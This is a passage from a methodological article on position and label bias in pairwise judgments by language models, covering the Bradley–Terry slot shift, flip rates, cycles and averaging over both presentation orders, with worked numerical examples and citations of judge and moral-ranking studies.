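# Counterbalancing, permutation averaging and calibration for pairwise judgments by language models

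## What pairwise judgments measure and how order enters them

Pairwise judgment is a way of ranking things by showing a judge two at a time and asking which has more of some quality, such as sweetness, skill at chess or moral wrongness. The judge can be a person or a large language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. From enough verdicts, a researcher can rank the whole set and often estimate how far apart the items are. A language model's answer often depends partly on which option comes first in the prompt, or on whether an option is labelled "1" or "2". Researchers have several ways to measure and correct for this dependence, which differ in how much computation they need and in what they assume about the bias.

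The method is much older than the models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, arranged in all 171 possible pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, and had to pick one even when the two seemed equal. Thurstone's idea was that the size of the majority carries information. If 90% of judges call A worse than B, while only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do. Nobody has to put a number on arson. The resulting scale draws on all the pairs at once, and it can overrule any one of them: 56% of the students picked homicide over rape, yet rape came out on top of the scale. (Thurstone allowed that this might just be unreliable data.)

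Rating n items takes n questions, against n(n−1)/2 for comparing every pair. Researchers usually justify the extra questions by saying that models use rating scales badly. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked several models to score political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of one set of campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise comparisons produced better measurements than those raw scores. But averaging the nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, did at least as well as the pairs, so poor ratings alone are not a decisive argument for comparing. Another reason to compare moral violations is that a model that helps with decisions in law or medicine has to trade one value against another, and a forced choice between two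 wrongs tests that trade-off directly.

### A moral prompt, its slots and its labels

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used a prompt of this kind. It begins with a line of introduction and the instruction "Choose the situation you think is morally worse." Two one-sentence vignettes follow, headed "Situation 1)" and "Situation 2)", and the prompt ends by asking for only a number. In one vignette, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which represents a violation of physical care. In another, a woman sprays graffiti on the steps of a courthouse, which represents a violation of authority. Care and authority are two of seven principles that the researchers took from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the basic kinds of moral concern. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and using vignettes at six levels of severity brought the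 total to 126. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's choices fit any ranking of the principles. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, had already studied the same question in human judges.

Each option in such a prompt has a slot and a label, neither of which depends on what the option describes. The slot is the place, first or second, where the option appears. The label is the token that names it, here "1" or "2". Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its slot, and label bias, which some papers call token bias, is a tendency to choose it because of its label. Situation 1 always comes first in this prompt, so separating the two biases requires a different prompt.

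A swap pair consists of two questions that compare the same two options, once in each order. For example, a model might be asked which of two acts is worse, one involving cats and the other graffiti. If it answers "1" both when the cats come first and when the graffiti comes first, it has called each act the worse one. Choosing the same slot in both orders is called a flip, because the chosen option changes. To keep the same verdict, the model has to change its number when the order changes.

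### Reading a verdict

Most correction methods need the choice probability (the probability that the model picks one option over the other), not just an answer of "1" or "2".

The most direct source of a choice probability is the model's output distribution. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a single character), and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can stop at the first token of the answer, take the probabilities of "1" and "2", and divide each by their sum. If "1" has 0.55 and "2" has 0.43, the choice probability for the option labelled "1" is 0.55/0.98, or 0.561. The remaining 0.02 belongs to other tokens and is ignored, which is harmless when the remainder is small. Wasson and colleagues found that the two labels held on average 0.984 of the probability in Llama 4, the lowest of their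 five models, and 0.9999 in GPT-5.2. If the labels held only a third of the probability, the same calculation would describe a minor part of what the model was likely to write.

Reading the first-token probabilities takes only one query, but the method has two limitations. The provider has to expose the probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude models in that study. The probabilities also measure only a model's immediate answer, so the researchers had to run every model with its reasoning switched off. They acknowledge that models that elaborate before answering can reach different conclusions.

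Repeated sampling needs no access to the distribution. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, asked Llama models to choose between gambles, restricting each answer to one token. They ran every prompt with ten random seeds and in both orders, then pooled the 20 answers on each pair and used the share favouring a gamble to estimate its choice probability. When the true probability is 0.574, an estimate from 20 independent answers has a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to distinguish 0.574 from 0.5. Reducing two standard errors to 0.074, the difference between those probabilities, would take about 180 answers.

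Researchers can also let the model write freely and extract its choice from the text. This works with any model, reasoning or not. Each text yields only one verdict, though, so estimating a probability again requires repeating the question, and researchers have to decide how to treat answers like "both are equally wrong". With all three ways of reading the judgment, the model answers with a label. After a swap, researchers have to translate the label back into the option it stood for, which is easy to get wrong.

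### Cycles, and why they matter

A triad is a set of three options and the three verdicts between them. Verdicts are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. A triad is a cycle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking can match all three verdicts in a cycle, because the top option would have to beat the other two, and every option in a cycle loses to one of the others.

Cycles are the main thing to check for because few of the possible patterns of verdicts form a ranking. Seven principles give 21 pairs and 35 triads. If there are no ties, the verdicts on the 21 pairs can form 2,097,152 patterns, of which only 5,040 (0.24%) have no cycles and therefore rank the principles.

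When verdicts are probabilities, the definition of transitivity needs a threshold. The common choice is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires the choices made at least half the time to fit one ranking. If a researcher scores a flip as a tie, a triad can also fail without a cycle, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that this tie contradiction can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to one large enough to notice.

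A judge's verdicts can be transitive even when the order of presentation determines all of them. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists transitivity and commutativity (giving the same verdict in either order) as separate properties. If a judge always picks the first response and a researcher always presents pairs in alphabetical order, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. These verdicts form a consistent ranking, but it reflects only alphabetical order. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a model close to this extreme. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was shown the same two responses in both orders, it chose whichever came first more than 99% of the time.

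### The Bradley–Terry model with a slot shift

To correct for order one needs a model of how it combines with the options' content. The standard starting point works on log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p): zero at 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single number, its strength, and sets

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A) − (strength of B).

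In the moral case, strength means wrongness, and the "winner" is the act that the language model picks as worse. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in strength, so adding 5 to every strength leaves them unchanged. The statistical model rules out cycles in these probabilities. It also imposes the much stricter condition that the log-odds for A against C equal the log-odds for A against B plus those for B against C.

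Sport and food tasting both supplied a reason to extend it. A team wins more often at home, and a taster may favour a sample simply for coming first. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit Davidson and Beaver (1977) with the usual remedy, one extra constant for the advantage of going first. On the log-odds scale it is a shift, b:

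log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + b, if A comes first;

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) − b, if A comes second.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models, with a separate b for each judge. A positive b favours the first slot and a negative b the second. When two acts are equally bad, only b affects the choice, so a model with a b of 2.2 picks whichever comes first 90% of the time. The DeepSeek judge would need a b of at least 4.6, which corresponds to picking the first act at least 99% of the time. If b is zero, A's probability of winning when shown first and B's probability of winning when shown first add up to 1. With any other b they don't, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes this asymmetry in model judges.

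The formula also predicts which pairs will flip. If the verdict is the option with the higher probability, a swap changes the winner exactly when the absolute value of b is larger than the gap in strength, so close pairs should flip more often than distant ones. Brocai and Becker found this pattern when they had models compare school texts for readability. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of pairs in the quarter that human ratings put closest together, and on 96% in the quarter furthest apart. This fits a constant b, but it would fit equally well if b grew as the options got closer.

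A single position term assumes that the bias is the same in every comparison, which may not hold. Butler and Whelan describe an alternative in which every team has one strength at home and another away, and they warn that a single home advantage may look adequate only because there are too few games to show otherwise. A model's bias toward the first slot could likewise vary with the vignette. Other biases may also need their own terms. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds one for a judge's affinity with particular models, on top of the position term. Still, a single constant is easy to estimate and can save money. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) introduces a shift of this sort to avoid paying for both orders of every pair.

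### Three violations, A, B and C

An invented example makes the corrections easier to compare. Three moral violations, A, B and C, have strengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0, from worst to mildest. With no bias, the probability that the stronger of two options wins is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where gap is the difference between their strengths.

| Pair | Gap in strength | Unbiased probability that the stronger wins | Log-odds if the stronger comes first | Log-odds if the stronger comes second |
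|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.3 + b | 0.3 − b |
| B against C | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.3 + b | 0.3 − b |
| A against C | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.6 + b | 0.6 − b |

The pairs in this example are deliberately close. A b just above 0.3 flips the judgments of A against B and B against C, and a b above 0.6 flips all three.

Chance can produce cycles even when b is zero. If a researcher samples one answer per pair, and the answers are independent, the three answers will form a cycle about 23% of the time, against 25% for a judge that answers by coin toss. A cycle among single answers is therefore hardly evidence of intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, ask for evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before anyone declares a person's preferences intransitive, and the same caution applies to models. A test for intransitivity should use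 the choice probabilities, corrected for b.

Researchers use five procedures to separate a model's judgment of the options from b. Counterbalancing presents each option equally often in each slot, so that slot effects can cancel. Permutation averaging averages an option's probability over several orderings. Calibration with a content-free prompt replaces the options with an empty or meaningless string to measure the label prior (the model's leaning among labels or slots when there is no content to judge), then removes that leaning from the real answers. Estimation from a sample presents a fraction of the pairs in both orders, estimates the bias from them, and subtracts it from the answers to all the other pairs. Swap filtering keeps only the swap pairs in which the same option wins both times.

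## Measuring order and label bias before correcting it

Some models barely respond to order and others respond to little else, so it makes sense to measure the bias before paying to correct it. The measurement has five steps:

1. Ask about each pair in both orders, with the exact prompt and answer format of the main study.
2. Count the flips. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of swap pairs.
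3. Split the flips into first-slot flips (the model picked the first option both times) and second-slot flips (it picked the second option both times).
4. Use an exact binomial test to check whether the split is more lopsided than chance would make it.
5. Send some of the prompts again, unchanged, and count how often the verdict changes anyway.

The repeats are tempting to skip, but a flip rate is hard to interpret without them.

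### Noise produces flips too

A model with no position bias can still flip its choice when the options are swapped, if it samples its answers. Suppose it picks A over B with probability 0.7 whichever comes first. It picks the first slot both times with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, by choosing A when A comes first and B when B comes first. It picks the second slot both times with the same probability, so it flips on 42% of swap pairs. If the model picks A with probability p, the flip rate is 2p(1−p), which peaks at 50% when the model has no preference between the options.

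Two identical prompts to this model would also disagree 42% of the time, which is why repeats are the right baseline. The comparison still works when order does matter. Let p₁ be the probability that A wins when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that A wins when A comes second. If the answers are independent, then

flip rate = p₁(1−p₂) + p₂(1−p₁);

disagreement between identical prompts, averaged over the two orders = p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂).

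The flip rate minus the baseline is (p₁−p₂)², the square of the change in choice probability that order causes. Over many pairs, this difference is the average of those squares.

The direction of the flips gives separate evidence about position bias. If flips come only from noise, each is equally likely to favor either slot. If 15 of 20 flips go to the first slot, the exact two-sided binomial test gives p = 0.041. If 8 of 10 do, it gives p = 0.11, which is weak evidence despite the more extreme split. Small tests miss moderate biases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applied a sign test, which is the same calculation, to the number of questions on which a judge mostly preferred the first response. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29 questions (p = 0.458). If its true rate were 17 in 29, an 80% chance of detecting the bias would require about 260 questions.

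With enough flips, the direction of the bias is often obvious. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models compared news summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 794 second-slot flips and one first-slot flip. GPT-4o-mini produced 273 and 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to even, at 68 and 38, but that split still has a p-value of about 0.005.

If the Bradley–Terry model with a slot shift is right, and the answers are independent samples, the split between first-slot and second-slot flips also indicates the size of the bias. The ratio of first-slot to second-slot flips is p₁(1−p₂) divided by p₂(1−p₁), which equals e^(2b) however far apart the options are in strength. For example, if the invented violation A is stronger than B by 0.3 and b is 1.0, A wins with probability p₁ = 0.786 when it comes first and p₂ = 0.332 when it comes second. The answer then flips on 60% of swap pairs,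 while answers to identical prompts disagree 39% of the time, and first-slot flips outnumber second-slot flips by 7.4 to 1.

### Flip rates in recent judges

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, carried out most of these steps. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The researchers kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, because judges tend to favour longer summaries. Four judging set-ups, one of which used a model that had also written summaries, then compared the summaries two at a time. Each judge was given 1,200 swap pairs and had to pick a winner. The researchers ran all the comparisons twice, once with the article before the two summaries and once with it after them.

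Flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b, with the article last, to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, with the article first. The researchers also sent identical prompts three times for a quarter of the articles in the article-last layout.

| Judge | Article first: first-slot flips | Article first: second-slot flips | Article last: first-slot flips | Article last: second-slot flips | Article last: disagreement between identical prompts |
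|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

DeepSeek favoured the first summary by 52 to 1 when the article came before the summaries, and the second by more than 3 to 1 when the article came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. A judge's position bias therefore depends on the layout, so a researcher can't reuse one figure for every layout.

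The results for GPT-OSS-120b show why both the baseline and the split are necessary. With the article last, its flips divide almost evenly, 136 to 148, and a binomial test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.5). It flips on 24% of pairs, and noise alone would produce flips on about 15%. The other 9 points correspond to an order effect of roughly 30 percentage points (root mean square) on the choice probability. Order most likely pulls toward the first slot on some pairs and toward the second on others. A correction with a single b would do little for this judge.

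The repeats also matter because setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always give its most likely answer, did not make every judge deterministic. GPT-5-mini's interface has no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b samples while it reasons. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a roughly 40-fold spread in stability between judges. But low noise is not evidence of low bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge (0.992) and was also among the most position-biased.

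If the judge can also answer "Equal", a swap pair has four possible outcomes: the same winner twice, a flip, "Equal" twice, or "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. The last is also a disagreement. When Zarei and colleagues added the option to their plain prompt, flips fell in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's flip rate fell from 27% to 13%, but another 26% of pairs became "Equal" in one order only. DeepSeek almost never chose "Equal", yet offering it raised the model's flip rate from 53% to 70%.

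The tie option worked better when the judges first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared the two on one criterion at a time. Together, the tie option and the written analyses cut disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to criterion-by-criterion judging with neither. But much of the agreement between orders consisted of ties, and the same summary won in both orders on only 9% to 29% of the comparisons. Anyone who reports a disagreement rate with a tie option should report this percentage too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) also allowed ties, so its mean swap error of 31% across eight judges isn't directly comparable with a forced-choice flip rate.

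The answer format can reverse the bias as well. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned toward the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely, and toward the last-listed by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. (A pull toward the words "yes" or "no" is a further problem, which needs its own check.)

Easy questions produce far fewer flips. *Maya a1* (2026) had a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model sort short texts into a few categories, rotating the list of categories through every position. The model's answers changed on between 0% and 2.4% of items. A low flip rate on easy items is weak evidence that the rate will also be low on close moral comparisons.

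### Stability, consistency and the quality gap

The largest set of comparisons between judges comes from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*. They tested 15 judges on answers to general questions (MTBench) and software-development tasks (DevBench), and collected more than 150,000 judgments. Position consistency is the share of swap pairs in which the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders. To measure repetition stability, they sent each prompt three times, took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and averaged over prompts.

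The stability scores make the judges look more consistent than they are, because three tosses of a fair coin would score 0.75 on average. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MTBench, which means that two runs disagree at most 6% of the time. Its verdict changed on 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so order mattered. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.89, which means that two runs disagree up to 22% of the time, and its verdict changed on 43% of pairs after a swap. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges isn't random variation. These figures support that conclusion, but noise may account for a good part of the weaker judges' inconsistency.

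The direction of the bias varied with the task here too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no net bias toward either slot on MTBench but a clear bias toward the second slot on DevBench.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the two answers differed more in quality. But part of this relationship comes from how they measured quality. They used the judge's own win rates and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side, so a judge that flipped on every pair would put every win rate at exactly one half, and the answers would appear equal in quality. Brocai and Becker's readability result doesn't have this problem, because its distances came from human ratings. Similar wording is a poor substitute for closeness in quality. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the pairs that flipped were hardly more similar as texts than the pairs that didn't (0.876 against 0.868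 on a standard measure).

### Order effects in moral comparisons

Reversing the order changed the ranking of the moral principles, or the pattern of transitivity violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level that Wasson and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels. Sampling noise can't explain these changes, since the researchers read the probabilities directly. The count somewhat overstates the problem, because a reversal in one close pair is enough to change a ranking of seven principles.

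An unbalanced design can make a position bias look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study that gave models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. In the generated dilemmas, "Case 1" spared more people in 6,256 of 8,342 instances. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore spare the larger group 75% of the time. The dilemmas had similar imbalances for age, sex, fitness, social status and species.

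When Oh and Demberg renamed the two cases in each moral dilemma "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B's valid answers were almost always "(B)", and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. They then generated new dilemmas with each attribute equally likely to appear in either case. One version of OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% of these, and most of its measured preferences were close to zero, as they should be for a model that ignores the content.

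### Separating the slot from the label

An ordinary swap moves an option to a new slot and gives it a new label at the same time, so the b it measures is a sum of two effects. Call the pull toward the first slot s and the pull toward the label "1" l. If both are additive on the log-odds scale, four prompts separate them:

| Option A's slot | Option A's label | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|
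| First | 1 | gap + s + l |
| First | 2 | gap + s − l |
| Second | 1 | gap − s + l |
| Second | 2 | gap − s − l |

Here the gap is A's strength minus B's. The slot pull, s, is the sum of the log-odds from the two prompts with A first, minus the sum from the two with A second, divided by four. The label pull, l, is calculated the same way, using the two prompts that label A "1" minus the two that label it "2". If s were 1.5 and l were −0.5, the ordinary b would be 1.0, and a researcher who only swapped the options couldn't tell that the two pulls partly cancel.

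Oh and Demberg used three of these four arrangements: the standard prompt, a version with only the labels exchanged, and a version with only the texts exchanged. A model that follows the slot should choose the same text as before when the labels are exchanged, and the other text when the texts are exchanged. A model that follows the label should choose the other text in both cases.

Mistral 7B changed its choice on 10% of dilemmas when the labels moved and on 78% when the texts moved. This fits a position bias much better than the preference for a specific label to which Oh and Demberg attribute it. Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern, changing its choice on 37% of dilemmas when the labels moved and on 19% when the texts moved, as one would expect if its position and label biases partly cancelled.

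These percentages include noise because Oh and Demberg sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6. They treated 0% change as the mark of a robust model, but no model sampled this way would reach that on close dilemmas. They also didn't repeat identical prompts, which would have measured the noise. The closest thing to a baseline is their trivial edit of adding a double bar between the instruction and the cases, which changed 11.5% of Mistral's answers, at least as many as relabelling did.

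Removing the labels is another way to isolate the effect of the slot. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried this on 20 models, using multiple-choice exams. To measure bias, they computed each model's accuracy on the questions where a given letter was the correct answer, then took the standard deviation across letters. For GPT-3.5-turbo on the MMLU exam, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" might name the first option, left it at 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that label bias was the main cause of the uneven accuracy.

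That conclusion did not hold for every model. LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B, among others, still had a pronounced slot bias without letters, and for two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on some exams. Removing labels also changes how the model answers. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole answer texts, which usually lowered accuracy.

*GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of option bias as disputed. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions and decided where to put the correct answer. They put it first more often when the options had no letters. Writing questions is different from judging options, so this doesn't contradict the 2023 result, but it is a reason to run the four prompts on the model being used.

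### How a slot pull makes cycles and hides them

As the alphabetical example showed, a judge that always picks the first slot looks perfectly transitive if every pair follows one list order. If the researcher randomises the order of each pair, each item is equally likely to win. The three verdicts in a triad then have eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of triads will cycle on average. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the judge produces a cycle every time.

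A less extreme bias can do the same. Take the three violations with strengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and a b of 1.0.

| Printed first in each pair | A against B | B against C | A against C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | A wins, 0.786 | B wins, 0.786 | A wins, 0.832 | Correct ranking |
| B, C, C | B wins, 0.668 | C wins, 0.668 | C wins, 0.599 | Reversed ranking |
| A, B, C | A wins, 0.786 | B wins, 0.786 | C wins, 0.599 | Cycle |
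| B, C, A | B wins, 0.668 | C wins, 0.668 | A wins, 0.832 | Cycle, the other way round |

In the "A, B, C" row, C's log-odds against A are −0.6 + 1.0, or 0.4, so the mildest violation beats the worst. All three winners have probabilities above one half, so the result violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though the underlying strengths are in perfect order. More sampling wouldn't remove the cycle, because these are the true probabilities for those prompts. The "B, C, A" arrangement cycles more easily, as soon as b exceeds 0.3.

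Bias can also hide a real cycle. Suppose a model's unbiased log-odds are 0.3 for A over B, B over C and C over A. If the bias toward the first option, b, is 1.0 and every pair is shown in list order, the measured log-odds are 1.3 for A over B, 1.3 for B over C and 0.7 (−0.3 + 1.0) for A over C, so the judgments look transitive.

One of Wasson and colleagues' results may be a case of false transitivity. At the fourth severity level, Grok's choices fitted a ranking in each presentation order, but physical care was the worst violation in one ranking and the second mildest in the other. Swapping the order changed Grok's choice on 18 of the 21 pairs. A strong bias toward one slot would produce this pattern if the prompts presented the items in a fixed list order. Grok's choices in either order alone would have passed a transitivity test.

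To cancel the slot effect within a pair, a researcher has to ask about that pair in both orders. Giving every option an equal number of turns in each slot is not enough. Suppose a researcher places the seven moral principles in a circle and prints each one first when pairing it with the next three. This covers all 21 pairs once, and every principle comes first three times and second three times. A judge that always picks the first slot would give each principle three wins, and 14 of the 35 triads would be cycles, the largest number possible with seven items.

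## Asking in every order and averaging the answers

Once a researcher has asked about a pair in both orders, the two answers have to become one result. As before, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that A wins when it comes first and when it comes second. Researchers mostly use one of three rules:

- Average the probabilities, (p₁ + p₂)/2.
- Average the log-odds of p₁ and p₂, then turn the result back into a probability.
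- Compare the two verdicts. An option that wins in both orders wins the pair, and anything else is a tie.

They can also halve the cost by asking about each pair only once, in an order picked at random.

Most of this work on language models goes back to 2023. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score its own answers to 80 questions against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. To counter this bias, they scored every answer in both positions and averaged the scores. At the same cost, three scorings in each order matched human verdicts a little more often than six scorings in one order (62.5% against 60.9% with GPT-4 as the judge, 58.7% against 55.6% with ChatGPT). Those gains amount to between one and three of the 80 questions.

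In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed the tie rule, which they called conservative, and random assignment, which they called more aggressive. They used the tie rule in their experiments.

### Why averaging picks the right winner

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model with a constant slot shift is correct. Write d for A's strength minus B's, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts log-odds into a probability. Then p₁ = σ(d + b) and p₂ = σ(d − b). Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), p₂ also equals 1 − σ(b − d), so

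(p₁ + p₂)/2 − ½ = ½ [σ(b + d) − σ(b − d)].

The function σ always increases with x, so the right-hand side is positive when d is positive, negative when d is negative, and zero when the options are equally strong. The averaged probability therefore stays on the correct side of one half, however large b is.

Averaging the log-odds does better still. The two values are d + b and d − b, and their average is exactly d.

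The two averages also always give the same winner, whatever the bias. The averaged probability is above one half when p₁ is greater than 1 − p₂. Log-odds rise with probability, so this happens exactly when the log-odds of p₁ are greater than the log-odds of 1 − p₂, which are the log-odds of p₂ with the sign reversed. The condition is therefore that the two log-odds add up to more than zero. The proof works only for two answers. If a researcher also varies the wording and gets probabilities of 0.01, 0.8 and 0.8, they average to 0.54, but the averaged log-odds are −0.61, so the two averages give different winners.

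For the invented violations A and B with a b of 1.0, the probabilities in the two orders are 0.786 and 0.332. They average to 0.559, but the true value is 0.574. The corresponding log-odds, 1.3 and −0.7, average to 0.3, which converts back to 0.574. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of b. Three of these (0.11, 0.57 and 2.35) are the sizes of the position effects that *BayesJudge* estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, used here as values of b. Those judges favored the second slot, which would swap the second and third columns and change nothing else.

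| Size of b | A first | A second | Averaged probability | From averaged log-odds | Tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.574 | A wins |
| 0.11 | 0.601 | 0.547 | 0.574 | 0.574 | A wins |
| 0.57 | 0.705 | 0.433 | 0.569 | 0.574 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 0.786 | 0.332 | 0.559 | 0.574 | Tie |
| 2.35 | 0.934 | 0.114 | 0.524 | 0.574 | Tie |

### What each rule loses

Averaging probabilities shrinks the apparent gaps between options. For options that are close in strength, it multiplies the gap by 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), which is 0.79 when b is 1.0 and 0.32 when b is 2.35. If all the comparisons share the same b, every small gap shrinks by about the same factor and the options keep their order. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because two models that assign the same strengths to the options will appear to differ in decisiveness if one has a larger position bias.

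Averaging log-odds avoids this, but it is unstable when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Moving a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes its log-odds from 6.9 to 9.2, so a tiny error in a near-certain answer can outweigh the answer from the other order. If a researcher estimates the probabilities by sampling and A wins ten times out of ten, the log-odds are infinite. Researchers usually fix this by adding half a win to each side before taking the logarithm. Averaging the probabilities works just as well for deciding who won, with fewer problems. Log-odds are useful when the size of the preference matters and the provider exposes the probabilities.

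The tie rule throws away the most. With a b of 1.0, even A against C, the widest gap in the example, comes out as a tie, because A's probability is 0.832 when it comes first and 0.401 when it comes second. The average of 0.617 points clearly to A. In the MT-Bench study's test of position bias, both answers came from the same model and were often hard to tell apart. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders on 65% of those pairs, and an early Claude model did so on 24%. The rule would turn about three quarters of that Claude model's comparisons into ties. (Ties also affect how often a set of verdicts looks intransitive.)

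Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the probabilities discarded in reducing a judgment to a single verdict are useful. They had models choose between a better and a worse response in both orders, then combined the two results either as probability distributions or after reducing each to its most likely verdict. A tie scored half a point, so averaging the distributions could raise accuracy only if it picked the better response in more than half of the pairs that would otherwise have tied. On the RewardBench test set, with no written reasoning, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.7% to 90.5% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 58.9% to 68.6%. Averaging doesn't help when the judge's probabilities favor the wrong response. On MT-Bench questions, it lowered Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy from 43.0% to 33.4%.

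The same experiments show why this advantage can disappear with models that reason before answering. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, the average standard deviation of its judgments on RewardBench pairs fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. If p₁ and p₂ are both close to 0 or 1, their average is close to 0, one half or 1, so averaging is effectively the same as the tie rule. A researcher who wants a graded probability from such a model has to sample several complete answers in each order.

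### One random order per pair

If a coin toss decides the order and the model then gives one sampled answer, A wins with probability (p₁ + p₂)/2. This equals the averaged probability but takes one model call instead of two. However, the match holds only in expectation. For any single pair, the researcher sees one order with its full position bias, and these biases cancel only across many pairs.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) is a reasonable case for drawing a fresh random order for every call. Its judges produced 15,000 rankings of responses from five models. A response's chance of being ranked top varied only between 17.9% and 22.4% depending on its slot, where 20% would mean no bias. A study of seven moral principles that asks one question about each of the 21 pairs has far fewer judgments over which position biases can cancel.

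When a researcher makes two calls on a pair, using opposite orders is better than choosing each order at random. In the example where b is 1.0, the mean of the two sampled answers has a variance of 0.098 with opposite orders and 0.123 with random ones. The difference is (p₁ − p₂)²/8, so it is zero when order has no effect.

### Keeping the orders apart

Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately for transitivity and reported both results instead of combining the orders. At the third severity level, for example, Llama 4's choices in the original order fit a ranking with physical care at the top and authority at the bottom. In the reversed order, its choices among loyalty, fairness and liberty were intransitive. Reporting both results shows a disagreement that averaging would hide, but each result is still affected by the model's bias toward one slot.

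*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a similar separation to argue that order effects cannot explain intransitive choices. The inconsistencies persisted when the researchers recomputed their statistics within a fixed prompt and presentation order, so mixing orders did not cause them. Fixing the order doesn't remove the bias, though, and a constant bias can produce a cycle even when every pair follows the same list. Suppose a researcher always prints the items in the order C, B, A, and b is 0.4. On the log-odds scale, C beats B by 0.1, B beats A by 0.1, and A beats C by 0.2. Averaging the two orders for each pair would restore the correct ranking.

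### When the pull depends on the options

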